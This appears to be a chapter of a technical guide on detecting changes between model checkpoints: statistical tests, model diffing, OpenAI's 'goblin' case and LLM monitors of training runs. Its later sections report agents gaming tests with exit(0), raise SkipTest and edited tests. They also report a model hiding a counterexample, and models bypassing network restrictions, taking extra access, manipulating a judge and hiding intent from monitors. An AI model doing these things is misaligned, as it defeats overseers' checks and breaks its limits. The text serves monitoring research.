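Suppose a team suspects that a new checkpoint uses the word "goblin" more often than the old one. It gives both checkpoints the same prompts and counts the outputs that contain the word at least once, so a long story about goblins counts only once. If $a$ of the old outputs and an unusually high $b$ of the new ones contain it, the samples are the same size and the word is rare, the team can calculate

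$$z = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b}}.$$

If the true rate hasn't changed, $z$ falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. Using this range as the cutoff is called testing at the 5 percent level. Counts of 10 and 26 give a $z$ of 2.67, and a value at least that far from zero would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The team also needs to know how many outputs to collect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a change that is really there. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the number of outputs from each checkpoint is about

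$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new rates.

OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but did not publish the rate before the launch. If one output in 1,000 contained the word before the launch, the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.275 percent, and the team would need about 9,600 outputs from each checkpoint according to the formula. It would then expect to find the word in about 10 of the old outputs and 26 of the new ones.

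| Change in rate | Outputs per checkpoint, one word tested | Outputs per checkpoint, 10,000 words tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 7% | 900 | 3,400 |
| 0.1% to 0.275% | 9,600 | 36,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.152% | 73,000 | 270,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.0275% | 96,000 | 360,000 |

The third row uses the same assumed starting rate and a rise of 52 percent, the increase OpenAI measured for "gremlin". Detecting a small change in how often a rare word appears takes many outputs. Generating them takes most of the compute, since a program can count the words in 100,000 outputs in seconds.

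A company with a public product can count words in real conversations instead, but then the prompts may change along with the model. For example, people probably ask about goblins more often around Halloween. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts rules this out.

### Counting every word

A team that doesn't know which word to suspect can test every word. If it tests 10,000 words at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, it should still expect about 500 false alarms.

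The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,000 words, the level becomes 0.0005 percent, and $z$ has to exceed about 4.56 instead of 1.96. This requires nearly four times as many outputs, as the last column of the table shows. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. This is often enough when a person will look at each flagged word.

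A good guess about which words to test greatly reduces the number of outputs needed. If someone suggests "goblin" and "gremlin" in advance, the team has to correct for only two tests, and about 11,600 outputs from each checkpoint are enough to detect the rise in "goblin". But the suggestion can't come from the same outputs the team then counts, because someone who picks the most unusual word in a sample and tests it on that sample has in effect tested every word.

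Word counts can also miss changes in behavior that have no fixed wording. A model can flatter people in many ways, so the team would need a person or an LLM judge to label each output before counting the flattering ones.

### Tests on whole outputs

Other tests compare the checkpoints' outputs as a whole. They treat each checkpoint as a probability distribution over possible answers and check whether the two distributions are the same.

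One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two outputs are. The MMD between checkpoints $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of two outputs from the same checkpoint, and the last is twice the average similarity of outputs from different checkpoints. For example, suppose two answers to the same prompt have the same token at 24 percent of positions when they come from the same checkpoint, but at 20 percent when they come from different ones. The MMD is then $0.24 + 0.24 - 0.40 = 0.08$. If the checkpoints were identical, it would be close to zero.

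A permutation test then shows whether an MMD of 0.08 is more than chance would produce. The program pools all the outputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. If 12 of 1,000 such shuffles give a value of at least 0.08, the p-value is 0.012. The test requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this test to check whether companies that sell access to an open model serve the model its developer released. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They drew 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each model, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. At the 5 percent level, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a hidden watermark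 to the text. Its power was much lower against the very slight change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

They then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Because they tested some models on three sets of prompts, they applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing their 1 percent significance level by three.

The same test works for two checkpoints if the older one serves as the reference, but the changes it can detect depend on the kernel. If the kernel records only whether an answer passes an automatic check, the test can detect nothing but a change in accuracy. Gao and colleagues' kernel responds to differences in wording throughout an answer, but one unusual word in one answer in 600 would hardly affect it.

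The test can also miss a real change or report one when the model is the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its power to detect a smaller model with less precise weights stayed below 20 percent and was usually near 5 percent, which is no better than chance for a test at the 5 percent level. The same study measured large MMD values between copies of one model, apparently because the copies ran on different software. A team should therefore run both checkpoints on the same system, and first check that the test finds no difference between two batches from the old checkpoint.

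### A classifier as the test

A team can also train a classifier to guess which checkpoint wrote an output. It trains the classifier on outputs from half of the prompts and measures its accuracy on the other half, with no prompt appearing in both, so that the classifier can't do well by memorizing answers. If the checkpoints are the same, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-out outputs, an accuracy above 52.6 percent is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test. The test is one-sided because an accuracy below 50 percent wouldn't suggest a difference.

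If the classifier uses simple features such as word counts, the team can see which words affected its guesses most. A more complex classifier may detect subtler differences but is harder to interpret.

A classifier is a poor way to find one rare word. If "goblin" is the only difference and its rate rises from 0.1 to 0.275 percent, a classifier that has learned this will be right about 73 percent of the time when the word appears. It has to guess on all the other outputs, so its overall accuracy is only about 50.04 percent. Distinguishing that from chance with 80 percent power would take around 8 million held-out outputs, while a direct count would take 19,200 in total. Tests on whole outputs are useful when many things have changed slightly, but they can easily miss a change in one rare behavior.

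### Using the model's probabilities

Developers can see the probability that each checkpoint gives to every possible token, as well as the text it produces. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks an output from the model under test against about 100 outputs from a reference model, using the reference model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

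Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send a model the single letter "x" ten times and record the log probabilities of its most likely first tokens. They average the values for each token and use a permutation test to compare the averages with another model's. To measure how well this works, they made 290 altered versions of five small models and calculated the AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Their test's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.5 for guessing. Their test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

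Not every provider reveals these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a method that gets similar accuracy from text alone, using prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so the same prompt starts giving a different mix of answers.

These methods are good at detecting that a model has changed, but they show almost nothing about how. For example, an engineer who learns that the model now produces a different first token after the letter "x" still doesn't know what to investigate.

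### Describing the difference

Several newer methods describe what has changed. In the simplest, a language model reads answers from both checkpoints and lists the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had pairs of models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group as a claim that one model does something more than the other.

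Every claim was tested on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, an LLM judge decided whether the behavior was present and, if so, which model showed it more. A claim's frequency is the share of pairs in which the behavior appeared, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picked the model the claim named. Testing on new prompts matters because a language model can describe almost any random difference convincingly.

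One of their test models had been trained on risky financial advice. The claim that it gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4 percent), but was right in all 17. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found differences that Google had not documented. They confirmed by direct measurement that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with LaTeX math from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

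Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as dogs or sarcasm. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed the outputs of different models through a single "reader" model and recorded which of about 61,500 labeled features each output activated. They then looked for the features whose frequency differed most between models. This was two to eight times cheaper than having a language model read everything, and it found larger differences. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and found that it did about as well as the autoencoder method. The features more often pointed to specific tokens, such as the characters that draw a table, while the language model described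 the behavior in more general terms.

Jiang and colleagues also used features to find a pattern in the training data for an open model called Tülu 3. In 10,000 examples, answers to certain math prompts tended to contain the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data for correlations missed this one. The trained model learned the phrase and sometimes used it on programming questions too. The phrase came from formatting instructions for the model that wrote the examples, and it is unclear whether Tülu's developers wanted the trained model to learn it.

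*What's the Difference?* (2025) gives people who want to check the evidence themselves short token patterns that distinguish the outputs before a change from those after it.

All these methods could find bugs that nobody had thought to test for, but they would mostly find common ones. In 1,000 outputs from each checkpoint, the goblins in the earlier example would appear about once before the update and three times after it. The instructions given to the language model can make rare changes even harder to find. One prompt printed in *Search Arena* (2025) includes a small part of the data and asks for three general differences, with the most common first. This suits a summary but would exclude most rare quirks.

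The methods also miss any behavior that the prompts don't bring out. Kempf and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to assume the user was a woman. Neither method found this assumption, because it never showed in the answers.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of the goblin habit combined people's observations with counts at almost every stage. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI decided to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers and asked the team to include those words. Their use had risen by 175 and 52 percent respectively, but the overall level didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't investigate further at that point.

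With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both staff and users noticed many more creatures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists examples from users, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins." OpenAI then broke down its traffic by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions in Nerdy responses was therefore

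$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

times the rate in all the others.

This breakdown would also have made the habit much easier to find by reading. If 0.275 percent of all responses mentioned a goblin, once each, the rate would be about 7.3 percent in Nerdy responses and 0.09 percent elsewhere. A person would then need to read 40 Nerdy responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing a goblin, compared with about 1,090 responses drawn from all traffic.

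The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, so some odd metaphors were expected. But "goblin" had become more common with successive models, and staff suspected that training was encouraging it. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score the outputs containing those words higher.

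OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with the reward favoring the creatures in 16. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2.7 percent of the time. More datasets at the same percentage would be stronger evidence. But OpenAI picked this signal because it stood out, so the result needs some correction for the number of signals OpenAI compared.

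The comparison also doesn't prove that the reward favored the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A more direct test would be to replace "goblin" with a plainer word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but another reward that favored goblins everywhere could have produced the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, a team could train one model with the Nerdy reward and another without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026),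 a study of how fine-tuned habits spread to new contexts, includes a training set for a small version of this problem. The set contains answers mentioning goblins that a small model wrote when given the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

Reused training data probably made the habit worse. Developers often use one model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those rollouts contain goblins because the reward favored them, the next model learns to write about goblins more often, and its own rollouts may pass them to later models. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but judged most uses of "frog" legitimate.

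OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblin references immediately when they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

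People first noticed the habit, chose the words to count and suspected the personality training. Counts then showed how much the habit had grown, where it was concentrated and which reward favored it. Neither was enough alone, because the complaints were about overfamiliarity and didn't identify a cause, and OpenAI didn't think the large increase in the first count was worth pursuing. People also noticed the problem late, since two models with the habit had been released to the public before OpenAI found the cause.

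### Why a significant change may not be a fault

OpenAI could probably have found the increase without suspecting a particular word, by testing every word for a change in rate after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT produces enough text to make even small changes in rare words statistically significant. But the scan would also have flagged every other word whose rate had changed, possibly hundreds or thousands of them.

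The main objection to using these tests to find bugs is that updates are meant to change what the model writes, so two checkpoints almost never have the same distribution, and a large enough sample will show the difference. An update also affects text unrelated to it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and, after one pass through only 1,000 of them, could often detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. The single fine-tuning step detected with the letter "x" is an even more extreme case. A significant result alone is therefore no reason to stop a run.

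The size of the difference also doesn't show how serious it is. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and differences in accuracy on programming problems. In one comparison, both versions of a model did badly but the MMD was high, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Conversely, a small difference can be serious, for example when a model drops the minus signs in one answer in 50.

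### Comparing with a reference update

A team learns more by comparing the new update with one it already considers sound. If the rates of most words changed by less than half in earlier updates, a word whose rate has nearly tripled deserves attention, even when thousands of smaller changes are also statistically significant.

Audits of commercial models already use versions of this idea. Gao and colleagues accepted two precisions of each Llama model as legitimate and flagged a provider only if its outputs differed significantly from both. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial models every hour for more than four months and reported a change only when the test score was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that model's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, but the providers didn't confirm any of them, so nobody knows how many were real.

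For a single word, suppose the count goes from $a$ to $b$ in the new update and went from $c$ to $d$ in the reference update, with samples of equal size. The team can test whether the new change is larger with

$$z = \frac{\ln(b/a)-\ln(d/c)}{\sqrt{1/a+1/b+1/c+1/d}}.$$

If the count of "goblin" rises from 10 to 26 in the new update and from 10 to 12 in the reference, $z$ is only 1.36, which isn't significant. The rise from 10 to 26 was significant on its own, but this comparison also includes the uncertainty in the reference counts. For 80 percent power, the team would need about 40,000 outputs from each checkpoint instead of 9,600.

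If the team can do another training run, it can start from the same checkpoint and leave out the suspected part of the update. It then needs to compare only the two finished models. Counts of 26 and 12 would give a $z$ of 2.27, and the difference would be easier to attribute to the omitted part.

The reference model has to be free of the fault. GPT-5.1 already had the habit, so a team that had compared GPT-5.4 only with GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the increase.

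How often a word should appear also depends on what people ask for. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of repeated phrases in chatbot text, argues that frequency alone can't identify a tic, because technical terms and reassurance often need repeating. It recommends comparing the output with text written for a similar purpose and audience. By that standard, mentions of goblins are normal in answers about fantasy games but suspicious in advice about cleaning an oven.

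### Testing what the reward favors

The team can also check whether the reward explains an unusual change, as OpenAI did. Reinforcement learning often produces several rollouts for each prompt, so the data may already exist. The team selects the prompts for which some rollouts have the feature and others don't. It then calculates the average advantage,

$$u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\bar r_{i,\text{with}}-\bar r_{i,\text{without}}\right),$$

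where $m$ is the number of prompts and the two terms in parentheses are the average rewards for rollouts to prompt $i$ with and without the feature. As when sorting outputs by reward, comparing rollouts within each prompt keeps easy questions from distorting the result.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best possible model implies that an advantage of only about 0.1 points multiplies a feature's odds by 2.75, close to the growth in goblins after GPT-5.1. The team should therefore calculate $u$ separately for each reward signal, because a small preference in one signal can be hard to detect in the total.

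This greatly reduces the number of changes someone has to examine, but it doesn't identify the faulty ones, because a good reward also favors the features it is meant to encourage. If Google wanted Gemini to use more tables, for example, a reward that favored tables would be working correctly. Someone who knows what the developers intended has to look at the feature and decide whether the developers would want it.

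A reward check can also miss a fault that comes from training data. If a model learns to mention goblins from an earlier model's rollouts, the current reward may not favor those mentions. The team then has to search the fine-tuning data for the word, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

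## Using language models to read the outputs

A language model can read many more rollouts than a person. Some developers therefore have an LLM judge read them first, and people look mainly at the ones it flags. How much reading this saves depends on the judge's errors, especially how often it flags an output with nothing wrong.

### From rollouts to a reading list

The team gives the judge the full text of each rollout, including the chain of thought and any tool calls, and a prompt that describes the task and the kind of fault to look for. The prompt should also ask the judge to quote the passage that shows the fault, so that a person can check a flag on a 300-step transcript in a minute or two.

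The judge's prompt can name one fault, such as skipping tests, or ask for anything surprising, and this choice affects which bugs the judge can find. If an answer key has lost its minus signs, a judge looking for skipped tests will flag none of the affected rollouts. A judge that is shown the reward for each answer and asked whether it fits could solve the problem itself and find that a correct answer of −7 received no reward.

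When transcripts are very long, a model can summarize each part and then summarize the summaries, and a judge scores the final summary. But details get lost in this process. If a summary leaves out the one step in which an agent copied a leaked solution, the judge can't flag it.

A program then groups flags with similar descriptions, and a language model names each group. As with a reader's notes, sorting the flags by environment can point to a single faulty grader. People read a few flagged outputs from each group, plus some that the judge didn't flag.

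### How much reading a judge saves

Suppose a bug affects 0.05 percent of a run's million rollouts, or 500, and the judge flags 95 percent of faulty rollouts and 1 percent of sound ones. It then flags 475 faulty rollouts and 9,995 sound ones, so only 4.5 percent of the 10,470 flagged rollouts are faulty.

The fault is about 90 times as common among the flagged rollouts as among all rollouts. A person who reads flagged rollouts at random needs to read about 65 for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, compared with about 5,990 drawn from the whole run. At 20 minutes per rollout, that is about 22 hours of work instead of 2,000.

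With prevalence $p$, recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the judge's precision is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

The table applies this formula to the same million rollouts with different judges.

| Recall | Sound rollouts flagged | Total flags | True flags | Flags to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50,450 | 0.9% | 317 |
| 95% | 1% | 10,470 | 4.5% | 65 |
| 60% | 1% | 10,295 | 2.9% | 102 |
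| 95% | 0.1% | 1,475 | 32% | 8 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1,300 | 23% | 12 |

When a fault is rare, lowering the judge's false-alarm rate saves more reading than raising its recall. A judge that misses 40 percent of the faulty rollouts but rarely flags a sound one is more useful here than a judge that catches nearly every faulty rollout but also flags one in 20 sound ones.

The judge doesn't have to read all million rollouts either. If it reads 10,000 chosen at random, it will flag about 105, and a person who reads all the flagged ones has a 99 percent chance of finding the fault.

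These figures assume that the judge is equally likely to flag any faulty rollout. In practice, it may catch one kind of fault almost every time and another kind almost never. If the judge can't recognize a bug, someone who reads only the rollouts it flags won't see that bug, and would do better to read rollouts at random.

### OpenAI's monitor in a live training run

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues wrote in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that the only general strategy against reward hacking so far was monitoring agents by hand. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend, often by exploiting an objective bug. They thought manual monitoring was unlikely to scale as models' outputs became more complex. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a post about the same research,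 gives the example of a person trying to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

Baker and colleagues tried an LLM judge, which they call a monitor, while OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model of the time. The model worked as an agent on programming tasks that required it to add features to a code repository and make all the tests pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, which was worse at programming than the agent. The researchers prompted it to look for signs that the agent was hacking or skipping the tests instead of writing working code.

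During the run, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One exploited a bug that let the agent use the command `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run. The other used `raise SkipTest` to trigger an error that made the testing software skip a test. Once Baker and colleagues knew about these hacks, they could find them with a simple text search, and they used the results to measure the monitor's accuracy over the whole run.

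| What the monitor could read | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, `raise SkipTest` | Recall, both | Precision, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| The same plus the chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

With access to the agent's chain of thought, the monitor missed 5 percent of these hacks instead of 40 percent. The agent often stated its plan in its reasoning, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack".

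The precision figures are harder to interpret. The text search covered only the two widespread hacks, so a correct flag on any other hack counted as a false alarm, and the monitor's real precision was probably higher. But precision also depends on how common the hacks are, and these were very common. If they appeared in 20 percent of rollouts, a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 77 percent would mean that the monitor flagged about 7 percent of the other rollouts. At that rate, if a fault affected only 0.05 percent of rollouts, less than 1 percent of the flagged rollouts would contain it.

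The monitor was not clearly faster than people at detecting the two hacks. Baker and colleagues recall that researchers caught `exit(0)` at the same time as the monitor. The monitor found `raise SkipTest` first, but they think the researchers would probably have found it soon after, because the hack was simple and appeared everywhere. In both cases the team fixed the underlying bug during the run, and the hack soon became much rarer.

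The monitor probably helped more with hacks that worked only on particular problems. Where tests checked little, the agent wrote placeholder code. It also read expected answers from test files and wrote its own version of the data-analysis library pandas to replace the library's checking functions. In some environments, the developers had failed to delete compiled files that contained the reference solution, and the agent decompiled them. Those leftover files were an objective bug much like the solutions left in SWE-Gym's version history.

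Baker and colleagues report that, in programming environments, their researchers found few hacks that the monitor had missed. They call this evidence anecdotal and want a more systematic study. Someone who mostly reads rollouts that a monitor has flagged has little chance of seeing the hacks it missed.

### Anthropic's reviews of training transcripts

Anthropic has described several such reviews in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, describes a review of sampled training behavior with two analysis tools, Clio and Docent. The review found reward hacking and some tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

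One such task asked for a formal proof that, for all real numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$6(xy+yz+zx) \le (x+y+z)\left(x+y+z+\sqrt{3(x^2+y^2+z^2)}\right).$$

With all three numbers equal to −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is 0, so the statement is false. It is true for positive numbers, and whoever wrote the problem may have left out that condition. Claude Opus 4 found this counterexample in its reasoning but left it out of its answer and gave a plausible-looking attempt at a proof instead. A judge with access to the reasoning could find the bad task by reading about the counterexample there, while someone reading only the final answers would have to work out for themselves that the theorem was false.

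Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes a larger search. Anthropic already monitored for specific faults automatically and spent a lot of time reading rollouts by hand. To find anything these methods had missed, it used staged summaries of a sizable share of the model's behavior late in training. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked every summary for signs of concealment, distress, awareness of being tested and other worrying behavior. Staff spent several hours reading the transcripts this search produced and a small sample of others. They found cases where the model recognized that it was being tested, but no clear examples of unprompted deception or surprising harmful actions.

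By April 2026, Anthropic was applying the method to more of the training process. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.6 summarized several hundred thousand transcripts and scored each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It attempted this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. The summarization tool also flagged about 0.2 percent of episodes because the model had given itself more access than the task allowed, for example by recovering information deliberately hidden from it.

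| Behavior in training | Share of episodes | Random readings for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining more access than allowed | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Attempting to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| Succeeding in getting around them | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand for the whole assessment, which included the training review. A random sample of that size would probably have missed the successful attempts, but every 100,000 transcripts the model summarized would contain about ten of them.

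The review was less helpful in showing how the behavior would carry over to real work. Early versions of the model later took reckless actions during internal use, and Anthropic writes that the training review had shown only loosely similar reward hacking. Anthropic has since released newer models, and its June 2026 system card includes another training-data review.

### Testing a monitor on known hacks

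Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview system card, gives evidence on how reliable such monitoring is. Anthropic checks its training environments before a run. It fixed numerous problems this way, but some faulty environments still got through, so it also relies on monitoring during training.

To test that monitoring, Anthropic ran one key component of it on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component caught about 90 percent of the kinds of hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated them severe issues if they had appeared in training. This figure doesn't measure the share of individual rollouts caught, but a monitor doesn't need to catch every instance of a common hack. If a hack appears in 1 percent of 100,000 rollouts and the monitor catches a fifth of those, the team still gets 200 flags.

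The hacks that the monitor missed suggest which kinds are hard for model judges to detect. In one, the model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor recorded this as inefficient tool use. The monitor also didn't reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task, looked for tasks that offered easy points, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. It didn't flag another hack because an instruction in the prompt described the behavior as allowed. Anthropic deliberately adds such instructions, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that learning a hack is less likely to make a model misbehave in other ways.

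Several of these misses happen because the judge lacks context. A person who knows which parts of a task the grader checks can recognize when a model does only those parts, but a judge given only the transcript may label the work as merely incomplete. Adding the grader's code to the judge's prompt might help.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make the hacks harder to detect. A single attempt reduced the detection rate by 1 to 60 percent, but never enough to bring a hack below the severity threshold. The model got about 40 percent of the hacks below the threshold when it had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers this second setup unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

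### Searching for problems nobody specified

OpenAI has tried to find unexpected faults indirectly, by looking at how users react (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). LLM judges search past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user's mood got worse. For each one, they check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quote the evidence. They then group the problems by theme.

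Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. A worsening mood is therefore a useful but weak first filter. If 2 percent of other conversations contained violations, only about 4 percent of the selected ones would, and the judge would still have to identify which ones.

In one conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. No single reply was faulty, so someone grading replies one at a time would have had trouble finding the problem. In another conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and after several hours admitted it couldn't do the work. Sheahan writes that the judges also found some problems the users apparently hadn't noticed.

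To check the judges, Sheahan compared their findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with what OpenAI already knew. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 had a less casual tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched public feedback and release notes. This is good evidence that the judges can detect real differences between models, but it doesn't show how many unknown faults they miss.

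Stronger models make better judges. Sheahan tested three reasoning models on conversations that human experts had labeled and scored for severity. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, at matching the experts' severity scores and on F1, which combines precision and recall. Faults were more common in this test set than in real traffic, so the judges would have lower precision on ordinary conversations.

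The method uses conversations with a released model, so any bug it finds has already reached the public. Training rollouts usually have no real user whose mood could change, so a team could look for other signs of trouble there, such as a model writing in its reasoning that a task is impossible, as Claude Opus 4 did with the false theorem. The team could also have a judge estimate the quality of each answer without seeing the reward, and read the rollouts where the estimate and the reward differ most. Neither approach requires anyone to specify the bug in advance.

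### Errors that judges share

Using a judge as well as a grader model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 10 percent of a certain kind of wrong answer. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of those answers get past both, but if they accept the same ones, 10 percent do.

Training can make this worse when a language model does the grading, just as it can select for errors that human raters miss. The judge is then increasingly given text that a similar model has already scored highly. The confident wrong answer in Anthropic's test was a hack that got past both a grader model and a monitor. A judge from another developer may have different weaknesses, and a program that checks answers against the facts avoids the problem.

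A judge may also favor text by its own model family. Anthropic looked for this in a separate audit of Mythos Preview, which covered about 1,150 test scenarios. It ran each scenario once with Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The choice of model changed some findings, but Mythos Preview never came out significantly worse than an older model in one version and significantly better in the other. Anthropic saw no sign that the judges favored themselves.

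Both judges were Claude models, so this comparison can't rule out a bias they share. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same objection to a later Anthropic assessment, where most evaluators came from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Judges can have simpler biases too, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever of two answers comes first. A team can test for an order effect by showing the judge each pair in both orders. It can test for a length effect by adding harmless padding to some answers and checking whether the verdicts change.

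A judge also reads text written by the model under review, and that text can contain instructions to the judge. During internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview, an LLM judge rejected the model's code several times, partly because of a software error. The model then tried to manipulate the judge with text in its submission. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such attempts and thought this one would have fooled few models.

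### When the reasoning stops helping

OpenAI's monitor did so well largely because the agent wrote down what it was going to do. To find out whether this would last, Baker and colleagues trained a weaker agent in environments where it could edit the tests but was told not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The monitor could read only the agent's chain of thought.

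In ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more, but the monitor caught nearly all of it from about halfway through the run. The researchers then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The agent solved more problems honestly and cheated less, though still fairly often, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. In one rollout, the agent discussed sensible ways to fix the code in its reasoning, then edited a test so that it would always pass.

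A monitor that also saw the agent's actions would have caught edits this simple. But the experiment is a strong argument for keeping a judge's score out of the reward, including by accident. If a team rewarded its model for avoiding flags, the flags would disappear, and the team might conclude that the hacking had stopped.

Baker and colleagues point out that even fixing bugs could have a weaker form of this effect. If a team repairs only the bugs that its judge flags, the remaining hacks are the ones the judge can't detect, and training continues to reward them. They haven't found evidence of this, but the possibility is another reason to keep reading some unflagged rollouts.

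A model may also leave something out of its written reasoning even if it wasn't trained against a monitor. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found a few training episodes in which the model considered how a grader would score its work but didn't mention this in its written reasoning. In one, it considered how to hide certain actions from the grader.

It is hard to measure how common such omissions are. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had no good dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning reflects its real motives, because its best earlier tests relied on misbehavior that recent models rarely show.

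Some objective bugs involve no plan that could appear in a model's reasoning. A model trained on the faulty answer key, for example, may learn to drop minus signs without mentioning it. The chain of thought is most useful when a model knowingly exploits a fault, as it had to in both of OpenAI's widespread hacks.

### Correcting the judge's rate with human labels

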